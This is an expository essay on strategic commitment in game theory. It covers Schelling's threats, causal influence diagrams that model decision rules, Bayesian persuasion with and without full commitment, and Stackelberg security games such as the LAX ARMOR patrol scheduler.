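The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a central topic in the study of conflict. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) deals largely with threats and deterrence between states. The forum post *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* summarises its account of threats and promises. In both, one agent makes its behaviour depend on the other's by committing to do something that will not be in its own narrow interest when the time comes. An agent that makes a threat commits to harming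 the other if it does not comply, even if this also harms itself, while an agent that makes a promise commits to rewarding the other if it does comply.

"Fight if entered" fits this description of a threat, because fighting gives the entrant a payoff 1 lower than staying out would, and gives the incumbent a payoff 1 lower than accommodating would.

The threat is part of a Nash equilibrium even if the incumbent can revise its rule. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it would have done after entry, so "fight if entered" is a best response. If the incumbent would fight, staying out is the entrant's best response. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this way of analysing games to von Neumann, who in 1928 defined games as sequences of moves and then reduced them to a single stage in which all players choose their strategies at once.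 In the one-stage version, the incumbent chooses "fight if entered" at the start and doesn't choose again after entry.

Subgame perfection requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including the one that begins after entry. There the incumbent gets more from accommodating, so its threat fails, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium has the entrant entering and the incumbent accommodating. This conclusion is right if the incumbent can still change its mind, but wrong if it has fixed its rule, because the analysis then gives it a choice after entry that it no longer has.

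Some writers reserve the word "commitment" for unconditional moves. The course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, for example, class threats and promises separately as conditional moves. Their example of an unconditional move comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. The other driver can see that this car will go straight, so an ordinary observation edge represents the situation well enough. A threat involves no such early action. The entrant cannot see a price war that will start only if it enters, so it has to learn the incumbent's rule in some other way.

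In the recurring game, a leader who moved second would use a threat and a promise together. Suppose that the follower chooses left or right first, and the leader sees this before playing top or bottom. Without commitment the leader always plays top, the follower goes left, and the leader gets 2. With commitment, the leader can threaten to play bottom after left, which would leave the follower with 0 and cost the leader 1. It can also promise to play bottom one time in a hundred after right. The follower then expects 0.02 from right and 0 from left, so it goes right, and the leader's expected payoff is

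0.99 · 4 + 0.01 · 3 = 3.99.

This is more than the 11/3 that the leader earns from its best commitment when it cannot see the follower's move.

### Fixing the rule from outside

One way to represent a commitment, used by Mishra and colleagues, is to intervene on the leader's rule variable, Π1, in the mechanised graph. The intervention sets Π1 to a particular rule and removes the arrows into it, so the leader's payoffs and the follower's rule no longer affect it. The arrow Π1 → D1 stays because the leader still acts by the rule.

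For a commitment to work, the follower must also know about it. Mishra and colleagues represent this by giving each agent a set of interventions it can see when it chooses its rule. An intervention is pre-policy in the earlier sense if every agent can see it, and post-policy if none can. The sets also cover the cases in between, such as a commitment that the leader knows about and the follower does not.

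Mishra and colleagues use the recurring game as their example, with the leader committing to bottom. As the previous section showed, the leader gets 3 if the follower can see this intervention and 1 if it cannot, but they print 2 instead of 1 for the private case. One of the example's formulas also has T where the text has B, so the 2 looks like a slip rather than a different idea of what a private commitment is.

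With the printed figure, a secret commitment would seem harmless, since the leader gets 2 with or without it. Secrecy also does harm in the entry game. If the incumbent secretly commits to fighting, the entrant still enters, and the price war leaves the incumbent with 0 instead of 1.

Visibility can also represent a successful bluff. Suppose one intervention publicly fixes the leader's rule at bottom, and a second, hidden one then forces the leader to play top. The follower has seen only the first, so it goes right.

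| Intervention on the leader | What the follower sees | Resulting play | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | top, left | 2 |
| Fix the rule at bottom | the intervention | bottom, right | 3 |
| Fix the rule at bottom | nothing | bottom, left | 1 |
| Fix the rule at bottom, then force top | the first step only | top, right | 4 |

So the value of an intervention on a rule depends on both the rule the leader follows and the rule the follower believes the leader follows. A diagram in which the follower observes the leader's action cannot distinguish between these two rules.

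### Who chooses the commitment?

Fixing Π1 shows the consequences of a commitment but not why the leader would choose it. To find the leader's best mixture, Mishra and colleagues work outside the graph. They calculate the leader's payoff under each possible rule and choose the best one, which plays top with probability 2/3. If the follower's payoffs changed, the graph with Π1 fixed at 2/3 would give the follower's new reply to the old commitment, but not the leader's new best commitment.

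The calculation has to happen outside because a best response in these graphs takes the other agent's rule as given. This leaves out the path Π1 → Π2 → D2 → U1, through which the leader gains from committing. Along this path, the leader's rule changes the follower's rule, which changes the follower's action.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) run into the same limit in *Discovering Agents*. They study how to tell from experiments which parts of a system are agents, and they count something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In one of their examples, an agent's action does not affect its own payoff, but its rule does, because another agent adapts to the rule. Their assumptions prevent agents from exploiting this effect, so their procedure classifies the first agent's decision as a chance variable. They leave open which agents would learn to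 influence their payoffs through their rules.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) also places the leader's choice outside the causal graph. The leader publishes a formula for predicting some outcome, and the follower changes its own characteristics in response. In one example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. A customer can learn how the formula works by requesting quotes from the insurer's website. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the true risk, while choosing another colour lowers only the premium.

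The formula is a decision rule, and the customer learns it before acting. Yet it has no variable of its own in the causal graph, which contains the car's characteristics, the claim and a variable for the customer's intervention. If f is the formula, e an intervention and R_e(f) the insurer's prediction error under that intervention, the insurer solves

min over f of [ max over e in E*(f) of R_e(f) ],

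where E*(f) is the set of interventions that are best for the customer given f. (The original has a supremum in place of the inner maximum, in case no worst intervention exists.) The inner maximum means that a customer who is indifferent picks whatever is worst for the insurer, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Kühne and colleagues mention averaging over the customer's best responses as an alternative.

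The causal graph helps the leader, here the insurer, find a good rule to commit to, even though the choice of rule is not part of the graph. Such problems are hard to solve in general, and the insurer may not know the customer's aims. If the formula uses only direct causes of claims, a customer who cares only about the prediction cannot lower it by changing something that merely correlates with claims. For two common classes of customer objectives, Kühne and colleagues prove that the insurer does at least as well with what they call the stable blanket as with direct causes alone. The stable blanket is a set of variables that can also include effects of the outcome that are out of the customer's reach.

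### Making the rule a decision

One can include the choice of rule in the model by adding a decision variable, C, whose value is the rule. The leader chooses C, the follower observes it, and the rule then determines the original action.

In the recurring game, C is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of top. The arrows C → D1 and C → D2 replace any direct arrow between D1 and D2. D1 is now a chance variable that is top with probability C. The follower's rule is π2(d2 | c), which specifies a reply to every mixture. One such rule is "go right if c is at most 2/3, otherwise left". Against this rule, the leader chooses 2/3 and gets 11/3.

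The entry game has the arrows C → D_E, C → D_I and D_E → D_I. The incumbent chooses a rule C, either "fight if entered" or "accommodate if entered". The entrant sees the rule and decides whether to enter (D_E). The rule and the entrant's decision then determine the incumbent's action (D_I). There is no loop, because the incumbent now chooses the rule before the entrant decides and acts on it afterwards.

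In the larger entry game, the entrant could adopt the rule "enter no matter what the incumbent commits to". The incumbent's best response is to commit to accommodating, which gives a Nash equilibrium in which both firms get 1. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because once the incumbent has committed to fighting, the entrant loses 1 by entering and would do better to stay out. The incumbent therefore commits to fighting and gets 2. Subgame perfection rules out the entrant's threat to ignore the commitment here, whereas in the original game it rules out the incumbent's threat to fight.

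The arrow between the rule variables also reverses. With Π1 fixed from outside, the follower's rule depends on the leader's. In the larger game, the follower sees C and doesn't need to know how the leader chose it, but the leader needs to know how the follower will respond. By Koller and Milch's test, the only arrow now runs from the follower's rule to the rule behind C, as when the follower sees an ordinary move. Adding C makes the leader's choice of a rule an action, so seeing the rule becomes a case of seeing an action.

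This works only if D1 carries out C automatically. If D1 remains a decision that the leader makes after choosing C, C is only an announcement, which the follower ignores, as it did the leader's promise to play bottom. The choice between drawing D1 as a chance variable and drawing it as a decision therefore determines whether the leader has committed or only promised.

In an earlier diagram, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt modelled agents whose actions a human can override. They treated the agent's policy as an ordinary decision and drew an information arrow to it from the override. Kenton and colleagues object that this arrow could be taken to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts. They instead draw an arrow between mechanism variables, so that the policy depends on how overrides generally work, and let the agent's decisions depend only on what it can see at the time.

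Their objection to C is strong whenever nobody chooses a rule at a definite moment. If a firm signs a contract or a developer releases a program, C stands for an event that others can observe and an experimenter could change, so it meets Kenton and colleagues' requirement that one should know how to measure and intervene on every variable. If a rule has grown out of habit or training, putting it in a decision box suggests a deliberate choice that nobody made.

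A leader can also commit to a set of rules without picking one of them. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) adds a stage before play in which each agent chooses a class of policies. An agent can restrict itself to acting on instinct, to choosing deliberately, or to noticing what its instinct suggests and then deciding whether to follow it. The paper assigns each combination of classes the payoffs from a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those classes, and the agents choose their classes based on these payoffs. If a restricted game has several equilibria with different payoffs, as the entry game does, this method doesn't determine which payoffs to use.

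In the recurring game, suppose the leader restricts itself to playing top at most 66 per cent of the time, and the follower knows this. Top is still the better move for the leader, so it plays top as often as it can. The follower goes right, and the leader gets 3.66, almost as much as from its best commitment. Unlike the committed leader, this one has no wish to deviate within its limit, though it would still like to remove the limit.

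With C in the diagram, the follower can have an arrow from the rule, the action, or both. Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, compares followers who see only the leader's action with followers who also see the type of reasoning that produced it. The extra information did not change the outcome in any of 100 test games. According to Thumm, this is because a rational follower responds to the action and has no further use for the reasoning behind it.

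This holds in the recurring game, where a follower who sees the action gains nothing from also seeing the rule, but it does not hold in general. In Koller and Milch's card game, the second player sees the bet and still needs to know how often the first player bets on bad cards. Thumm also did not test the case in which the follower learns the rule but not the action, which is the case where the leader's payoff rose to 11/3. Thumm's results therefore only weakly support the broader conclusion that causal reasoning can give no advantage under standard equilibrium concepts.

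### Is the larger game enough?

If adding C turns a commitment into an ordinary move, one might drop commitment as a separate idea and analyse the larger game with standard tools. Conitzer considers this for game trees. The argument for it is that the tree correctly shows who moves when and with what information, and its subgame perfect equilibrium gives the right answer, so a second solution concept seems unnecessary. Conitzer also thinks the tree may offer the easiest justification for the solution in epistemic game theory, which derives behaviour from what players believe about each other.

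For mixed commitments, however, the tree is infinitely large, because it needs a separate branch for every possible mixture. It also doesn't show that some branches are mixtures of others. With two actions, one can draw the mixtures in order from left to right, but that order isn't part of the formal tree, which has only a set of moves at each point. Conitzer finds a similar idea in Schelling, that writing commitment moves into a standard representation of a game abstracts away what one wanted to study.

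Treating commitment as a move in a larger game also makes some results awkward to state. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best mixture to commit to is the one that guarantees the leader the most against the worst possible reply. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the leader's Nash equilibrium strategies are the same mixtures. Nash equilibrium and optimal commitment are therefore two ways to extend the same solution to other games, but someone who meets commitment only as a move in a larger tree is likely to see Nash equilibrium as the only one. Another result is that a leader does at least as well by committing to its best mixture as in any Nash equilibrium, if ties go its way. This compares two solutions of one game, but has to be stated as a comparison between two different games when commitment is a move in the larger one.

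Conitzer's closest parallel is correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately advises each player. One could define it as a Nash equilibrium of a game enlarged with signals, but game theorists usually treat it as a concept in its own right. Conitzer admits that the parallel may be imperfect, because a commitment enlarges the game in one particular way, while different correlated equilibria may need different signals. A single scheme that sent all the signals together would remove this difference.

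Conitzer keeps both views and compares them to the drawing that looks like either a young woman or an old one. The strongest argument against the larger game is computational. The linear programs for finding the best commitment work directly on the original payoff table, and a solver that had to search the larger game's infinite tree would miss them.

These objections are weaker against a causal diagram than against a tree. The diagram adds only one variable, C, however many rules there are. The distribution of D1 given C specifies c as the probability of top, so the diagram keeps the connection between a mixture and its actions that the tree loses. The computational problem remains, because C can take infinitely many values in the recurring game and many methods for these diagrams assume finitely many. This problem does not arise in the entry game with pure rules, where C has only two values.

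Which way to draw the commitment depends on the question. An analyst can intervene on Π1 to find out what would happen if a particular rule were in force, and which agents would have to know about it. To predict which rule the leader will adopt, or how that would change with the follower's payoffs, the analyst needs C.

### What an arrow between two rules can stand for

In the mechanised graph without C, an arrow from Π1 to Π2 means that the follower's rule varies with the leader's. This could come about in at least three ways, and the arrow does not show which.

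An arrow between two decision rules can mean mutual best response. The follower works out what the leader will do from the leader's payoffs and chooses its reply, without receiving any information about the leader's rule itself. In a simultaneous game, arrows in both directions between the players' rules usually mean this.

Another is training or repetition, which Kenton and colleagues use to make mechanism variables concrete. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The experimenter puts the mouse back many times, and it adapts its rule to earlier results. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes how often the cheese is on the right in every round and waits for the mouse to adjust. To intervene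 on an object-level variable, the experimenter moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so it has no chance to adapt.

They also show how an arrow between mechanisms can come from ordinary observations. For example, when an agent chooses twice between slot machines, its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first round and what that machine paid. Removing the first round's choice and payment from the graph and merging the mechanisms of the two rounds leaves an arrow from the payment mechanism to the policy. The arrow is shorthand for a history in which the agent saw particular outcomes but never saw the mechanism.

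The remaining possibility is inspection, in which the follower reads the leader's rule before play begins, for example in a contract or a program. The follower needs no history of play, and it can learn about parts of the rule that play never reaches.

Kenton and colleagues give a general test for an arrow, which is to hold every other variable fixed by intervention, set the suspected cause to different values, and check whether the suspected effect changes. The test would detect an arrow from Π1 to Π2 for a follower that inspects the rule and, given enough rounds, for one that learns from experience. To tell these two kinds of follower apart, the experimenter has to control how the follower could have found out the rule.

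Suppose the repeated game starts with the leader playing top and the follower playing left, and the follower learns its own payoff after each round. The table shows the follower's choice in three experiments that build on this setup.

| Experiment | Follower that reasons only from known payoffs | Follower that learns only from past rounds | Follower that inspects the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the leader's rule to bottom without an announcement, and look at the next round | left | left | right |
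| Make the same switch, and look after many rounds | left | right | right |
| Announce new payoffs that make bottom better for the leader, but secretly hold its rule at top | right | left | left |

Real agents may combine these methods, and a follower that reasons from payoffs would presumably start to doubt its reasoning after losing for long enough. The experiments would still show which source of information the follower relied on at each stage.

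Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy usually stops adapting once training ends, so the training process counts as an agent under their definition and the finished policy generally does not. Suppose the follower is a finished policy that takes the leader's rule as an input. It goes right if the leader's rule is to play top half the time, and left if the rule is to play top three quarters of the time. The follower's action changes with the leader's rule, but its own rule, the function from input to action, stays the same. The correct arrow is therefore C → D2, an ordinary observation edge from a variable whose value is a rule. An arrow from Π1 to Π2 would wrongly imply that the follower's policy was still changing.

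In the entry game, learning from past play differs from inspecting the incumbent's rule, even over many rounds. If every entrant stays out, the incumbent can switch from "fight if entered" to "accommodate if entered" without any visible change in play. An entrant that inspects the rule would notice at once and come in. An entrant that learns only from past rounds has no evidence of the switch unless some firm enters, and the incumbent has to fight that firm to deter such learners. If an entrant tests the market in one round out of a hundred and the incumbent fights every time, the incumbent averages 1.98 per round, instead of the 2 it would get if the entrant could read the rule and stayed out.

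## A sender whose messages are seen, with and without the rule behind them

The entrant needs to know only the incumbent's rule. In the games below, the follower sees the leader's action but still needs to know the leader's rule to tell what that action is evidence of. Koller and Milch's card game is an example.

### What a degree reveals about a worker

In the job-market game described earlier, workers are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The firm sees whether a worker has a degree but not which type the worker is. If the firm believes the worker is hard-working with probability h, it expects 3h − 2(1 − h) from hiring and −h from refusing, so it should hire whenever h is at least 1/3.

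The firm cannot work out h from the degree alone, because h depends on who goes to university. If only hard-working people go, h is 1, and the firm should hire. If everyone goes, h is still 1/2, and the firm should also hire. If only lazy people go, h is 0, and the firm should refuse.

A firm that cannot see the worker's rule has to infer it from the payoffs, and this game has several equilibria. The worker's expected payoff is 5 if nobody goes to university, 4 if hard-working workers go half the time and lazy ones never go, and 7/2 if everyone goes. Hammond and colleagues ask what an analyst who assumes equilibrium play can conclude about this payoff after seeing either that the worker went to university or that the worker's rule is "always go". The table gives their answers for these observations and their opposites.

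| Observation | Worker's expected payoff in the equilibria that remain |
|---|---|
| The worker has a degree | 4 or 7/2 |
| The worker's rule is "always go" | 7/2 |
| The worker has no degree | 5 or 4 |
| The worker's rule is "never go" | 5 |

Seeing an action excludes only the equilibria in which that action never happens. Seeing a worker's degree therefore doesn't exclude the equilibrium in which hard-working workers go to college half the time. Seeing the rule "always go" does, because an observed rule excludes every equilibrium that contains a different rule.

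The action also carries information that the rule lacks. Suppose the analyst knows that hard-working workers get a degree half the time and lazy ones never do. Knowing only this rule, the analyst still considers the worker equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. If the analyst then sees that the worker has a degree, the worker must be hard-working.

### Why the rule matters although the firm sees the degree

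The relevance test from the first section shows how the worker's rule affects the firm's best choice. Call the worker's decision D1, the firm's decision D2, the worker's temperament T and the firm's payoff U2. Mishra and colleagues trace the path

Π1 → D1 ← T → U2.

The degree, D1, is a collider on this path, like the bet in the card game, so the path opens when the firm sees the degree. The worker's rule determines what the firm can infer about temperament from the degree, and temperament affects the firm's payoff.

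If the firm could not see the degree, which is a collider, the path through it would be closed, and the firm would have no use for the worker's rule. In the recurring game, hiding the move makes the rule useful instead.

| | Recurring game | Job market |
|---|---|---|
| Follower does not see the move | the leader's rule can matter | the worker's rule does not matter |
| Follower sees the move | the leader's rule does not matter | the worker's rule can matter |

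The difference comes from how the move affects the follower. In the recurring game, the leader's move changes the follower's payoff directly, so a follower who cannot see the move wants to know how likely each one is. A degree does not change what the worker is worth to the firm. It matters only as evidence of the worker's temperament, so it is no use to a firm that does not see it.

Mishra and colleagues also show how an outside intervention can remove the dependence. Forcing the worker to go to university cuts the arrow from temperament to education, so a degree no longer provides any information about temperament. The announced lottery in the first section had the same effect.

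### The prosecutor's best investigation

The worker doesn't need to persuade this firm, which would hire an applicant it knew nothing about because 1/2 is more than 1/3. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who does need to persuade. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, who is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. With no further information, she acquits.

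The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing, for example, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the result honestly. The judge knows the design and sees the result. The design is the prosecutor's decision rule, and the result is the message.

Suppose the investigation reports "guilty" with probability x if the defendant is guilty and with probability y if the defendant is innocent. After a "guilty" report, the judge convicts if 0.3x ≥ 0.7y. The prosecutor therefore solves

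maximise 0.3x + 0.7y

subject to 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, with x and y between 0 and 1.

Raising x increases the conviction rate and loosens the constraint, so the prosecutor sets x = 1. He then raises y until the constraint binds, at y = 3/7. The investigation always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and does so three times in seven for an innocent one. The conviction rate is

0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6.

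A perfectly accurate investigation would produce a conviction only 30 per cent of the time. The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

No investigation can do better, even one with more than two possible results. A report can raise or lower the probability the judge assigns to guilt, but the average over all possible reports must equal her initial 0.3. She convicts only when that probability is at least 1/2. If she convicts with probability c, the average is at least c/2, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

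The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because her verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has left her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" report, much as the leader in the recurring game left the follower indifferent between left and right.

### The judge needs both the rule and the message

The next table shows the conviction rate by what the judge can see. If she does not see the investigation's design, the prosecutor can change it secretly, and the rate shown is the equilibrium rate.

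| What the judge sees | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the result | 0 |
| The result only | 0 |
| The design only | 0 |
| Both | 60% |

In the recurring game, the leader did best when the follower knew the rule but could not see the move. The prosecutor needs the judge to both know the rule and see the message, because a judge who knows only the rule still believes the probability of guilt is 0.3.

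Suppose the judge sees only the result of the investigation, believes that the prosecutor is using the best investigation, and convicts after every "guilty" report. The prosecutor could then secretly switch to an investigation that always reports "guilty" and win every case. But a judge who expects this learns nothing from the report and acquits.

A smaller deception does not help the prosecutor. Without commitment, he uses only the messages that give him the best chance of a conviction. Averaged over these messages, the probability of guilt is still 0.3, so at least one of them leaves it at 0.3 or lower. The judge acquits after that message. Since no other message gives him a better chance, she acquits after all of them.

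The graph shows the difference between the two cases. Let C be the prosecutor's choice of investigation, M the reported result and G the defendant's guilt, with the arrows C → M ← G and G → U2. The judge always sees M. If she does not see C, the test finds the open path

Π_C → C → M ← G → U2,

where Π_C is the rule by which the prosecutor chooses an investigation. She has to work out what he probably chose. If she also sees C, holding it fixed closes the path. She then faces an ordinary decision problem and doesn't need to work out the prosecutor's strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point when they note that the choice of investigation establishes what the messages mean.

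### Commitment and randomisation

The best investigation randomly treats some innocent defendants differently from others. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, prove more generally that in games with finitely many states and actions, for all but exceptional payoffs, a sender gains from commitment if and only if a sender who can commit gains from randomising.

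Suppose the best committed rule is deterministic, so that each state always produces the same message. If in some state the sender preferred the action that another message produces, he could occasionally send that message instead. Apart from exceptional payoffs, the receiver strictly prefers her current action after each message, so a small enough change would not alter her responses. The sender would gain, which contradicts the assumption that his rule was already the best. He therefore never wants to depart from the rule and would follow it without a commitment.

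A committed sender who is barred from randomising can still benefit from commitment. A prosecutor limited to deterministic investigations would choose the accurate one and win 30 per cent of cases, compared with none without commitment. But Kamenica and Lin find that, with two actions and many states, commitment adds nothing for about a quarter of all possible combinations of the two players' preferences.

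### When the sender can sometimes change the message

Real senders often have only partial commitment power. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) points out that the usual commitment assumption has three parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathers information, the sender discloses all of that information, and the sender cannot fabricate any. Researchers have relaxed these separately.

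Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a sender who announces an investigation but may get a chance to alter the result secretly. Suppose the prosecutor's announced investigation produces the message with probability χ, and otherwise he chooses the message himself. When he can choose, he always reports "guilty". An innocent defendant then gets a "guilty" report with probability χy + (1 − χ), and the judge convicts only if this is at most 3/7. The highest false-positive rate he can announce is therefore

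y = 1 − 4/(7χ).

If χ is 0.8, the prosecutor announces an investigation with a false-positive rate of 2/7. His occasional tampering raises the actual rate to 3/7, and he still wins 60 per cent of cases. He can maintain that share by announcing more accurate investigations until χ falls to 4/7, where the announced investigation must be perfectly accurate. If χ is any lower, the judge never convicts.

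Lipnowski and colleagues show that as the chance of tampering becomes very small, the sender's payoff stays close to its full-commitment value if that value doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. It can depend on tie-breaking when the sender has no way to remove the tie. In their example, the judge can convict with either a life sentence or the death penalty. She is indifferent between the two however sure she is of guilt, so a more accurate investigation does not remove the tie. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.25, the usual best investigation gives him 0.5 if the judge chooses life sentences and −0.5 if she chooses death.

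In Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022), as summarised in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), the sender commits only to the overall frequency of each message. In the prosecutor's case, the judge could check that 60 per cent of reports read "guilty", but not which defendants received them. The prosecutor cares only about convictions, so he would gain nothing by giving the same number of "guilty" reports to different defendants. His best investigation therefore remains credible, but only because he is indifferent. He would be just as happy to give "guilty" reports to a random 60 per cent of defendants, and the reports would then carry no information, even though their frequency would be the same.

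### When the sender can hide evidence

A sender may also carry out a public investigation honestly and then run further tests in secret. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that a sender using the best investigation would never want more information, which is true if he must disclose what he finds. If he can hide unfavourable results, he may want more.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei study this possibility in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), with drug trials as their main motivation. Companies register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. They cite a study of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only about 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

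In their example, the state is good or bad, the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the number chosen. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. Suppose this probability starts at 1/6 and the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. Half the time, the sender's best public experiment reveals that the state is bad. Otherwise, it raises the probability of the good state to 1/3, and the receiver chooses 2. The sender's expected payoff is therefore 1.

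Suppose that half of all senders can run one secret test, and the receiver cannot tell which half. When the public result leaves the probability at 1/3, a sender with a secret test can find out the true state and disclose it only if it is good. If the receiver responds to silence as before, this raises the sender's payoff from 2 to 3 in the good state and leaves it unchanged in the bad one. But a receiver who expects this strategy lowers the probability of the good state from 1/3 to 1/5 after silence, and so chooses 0. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of this example gives the sender the full-commitment payoff.

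The damage comes from the receiver's uncertainty about how many tests the sender can run. If the receiver knew that the sender could run exactly five, the sender could run five uninformative tests and disclose them all, proving that it had withheld no results.

Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any of the states the receiver still considers possible. For a broad class of ordered payoffs, they show that the sender can get the full-commitment payoff, however uncertain the receiver is about the number of tests, if and only if the best experiment leads only to credible beliefs. The prosecutor's investigation meets this condition. The judge already convicts after "guilty" and is certain of innocence after "innocent", so secret tests can't improve on either result.

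Arieli and Stewart go further and make all testing private. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender runs, and the sender chooses which results to disclose. He cannot fabricate results, and each disclosed result comes with the design of the test that produced it. They show that some equilibrium still gives the sender the full-commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and his payoff depends only on the receiver's action.

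The prosecutor can achieve this with a stricter test. Suppose he can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that he can run another. He picks a test that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so with probability 3/11 for an innocent one. He repeats it as often as he can and shows the judge a single "guilty" result if he gets one. Across all the tests, an innocent defendant produces at least one "guilty" result with probability 3/7, so a judge who sees one is again just willing to convict, and the conviction rate is 60 per cent.

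The two papers define equilibrium differently, which explains why this more optimistic result seems to conflict with the one from Dai and colleagues. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the receiver to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. A receiver shown conclusive proof of the good state may still act as if the state were bad, and this threat can stop the sender from disclosing it. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept such proof, which is more reasonable if the evidence is verifiable. In a version dated November 2026, Arieli and Stewart also consider the case where beliefs must respect the evidence. For senders who care only about the receiver's action, the condition they then need is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' credibility condition.

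In Arieli and Stewart's model, the judge sees the design of the test behind each result she is shown, but not the rule the prosecutor used to choose which tests to run and which results to show. She has to infer that rule from his incentives, so verifiable evidence replaces only part of the commitment.

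## Airport patrols: followers who learn a rule from imperfect evidence

The judge in the prosecutor example learns the design of the investigation before she sees its result, but someone planning to attack an airport isn't told how the police choose where to set up checkpoints. Attackers can watch the roads and estimate how often each one has a checkpoint. Models of airport security usually treat attackers as if they knew these frequencies exactly.

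### How the Los Angeles police schedule patrols

Since August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to choose which roads into the airport get a checkpoint. In November 2007, they also began using it for dog patrols in the terminals. Before ARMOR, they alternated checkpoints, so one that was active one day was inactive the next. Anyone who noticed the pattern could avoid them.

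Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, treat the police as the leader and the attacker as the follower. The payoffs depend on what each road leads to, how likely a checkpoint is to catch someone in that road's traffic, and the attacker's type. The program, ARMOR, computes the best mixture to commit to and then draws a schedule from it. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and the third road matters much less than the other two. A likely mixture covers the first two roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 per cent.

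The model assumes that attackers know this mixture but not which roads have checkpoints on a given day. Pita and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that attackers can observe security arrangements over time. To explain why commitment helps, they use the recurring game with the same payoffs, in a paper published two years before Letchford and Conitzer's.

ARMOR does much better than uniform randomisation by the model's own payoffs. For one Friday, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six teams assigned uniformly at random. Evidence from the field is weaker. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the scheduled checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. The police made several arrests at these checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues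 note that this was not a controlled experiment. These figures don't show whether attackers learn the mixture.

### One guard and two terminals

Suppose one guard protects two terminals. If the attacked terminal is unguarded, the defender loses 4 at the larger terminal and 2 at the smaller one. If it is guarded, the defender loses nothing. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

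If the guard is at the larger terminal with probability g, the attacker expects 4(1 − g) from attacking there and 2g from attacking the smaller terminal. Both equal 4/3 when g is 2/3. Any other g raises the expected payoff of one of the attacks above 4/3, and an attacker who knows g will choose that one. The best rule to commit to is therefore g = 2/3.

| What the attacker knows | Defender's best rule | Expected loss |
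|---|---|---|
| Neither the rule nor today's placement | larger terminal with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| The rule only | larger terminal with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Today's placement | larger terminal always | 2 |

The first two rows agree because, by the minimax theorem, the best commitment in a zero-sum game is also a Nash strategy. In equilibrium, an attacker who knows nothing attacks the larger terminal one third of the time.

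An attacker who sees the guard goes to the other terminal, so the defender does best by always guarding the larger terminal. If the defender kept the 2/3 rule, the loss would be 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 4 = 8/3, twice the loss when the attacker knows only the rule.

An observation edge from the guard's placement therefore raises the defender's loss from 4/3 to 2, while an edge from the rule leaves it at 4/3. The weights in the rule also matter, because a defender who splits the guard's time equally between the terminals loses 2 to an attacker who knows the rule, the same as if the guard never moved.

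### When the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

Real patrol games are not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues point out that an attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch him. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) studies a broader class of games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard covers it. Covering that target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but not necessarily by the same amount.

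They prove that the defender's best commitments are also Nash strategies if any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover just part of that set. The Los Angeles games meet this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best commitment gave the attacker more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold the attacker to, the defender could add a little cover to every target the attacker likes best while keeping those targets the most attractive. The attacker would still choose one of them, but it would be better guarded, so the original commitment would not have been the best.

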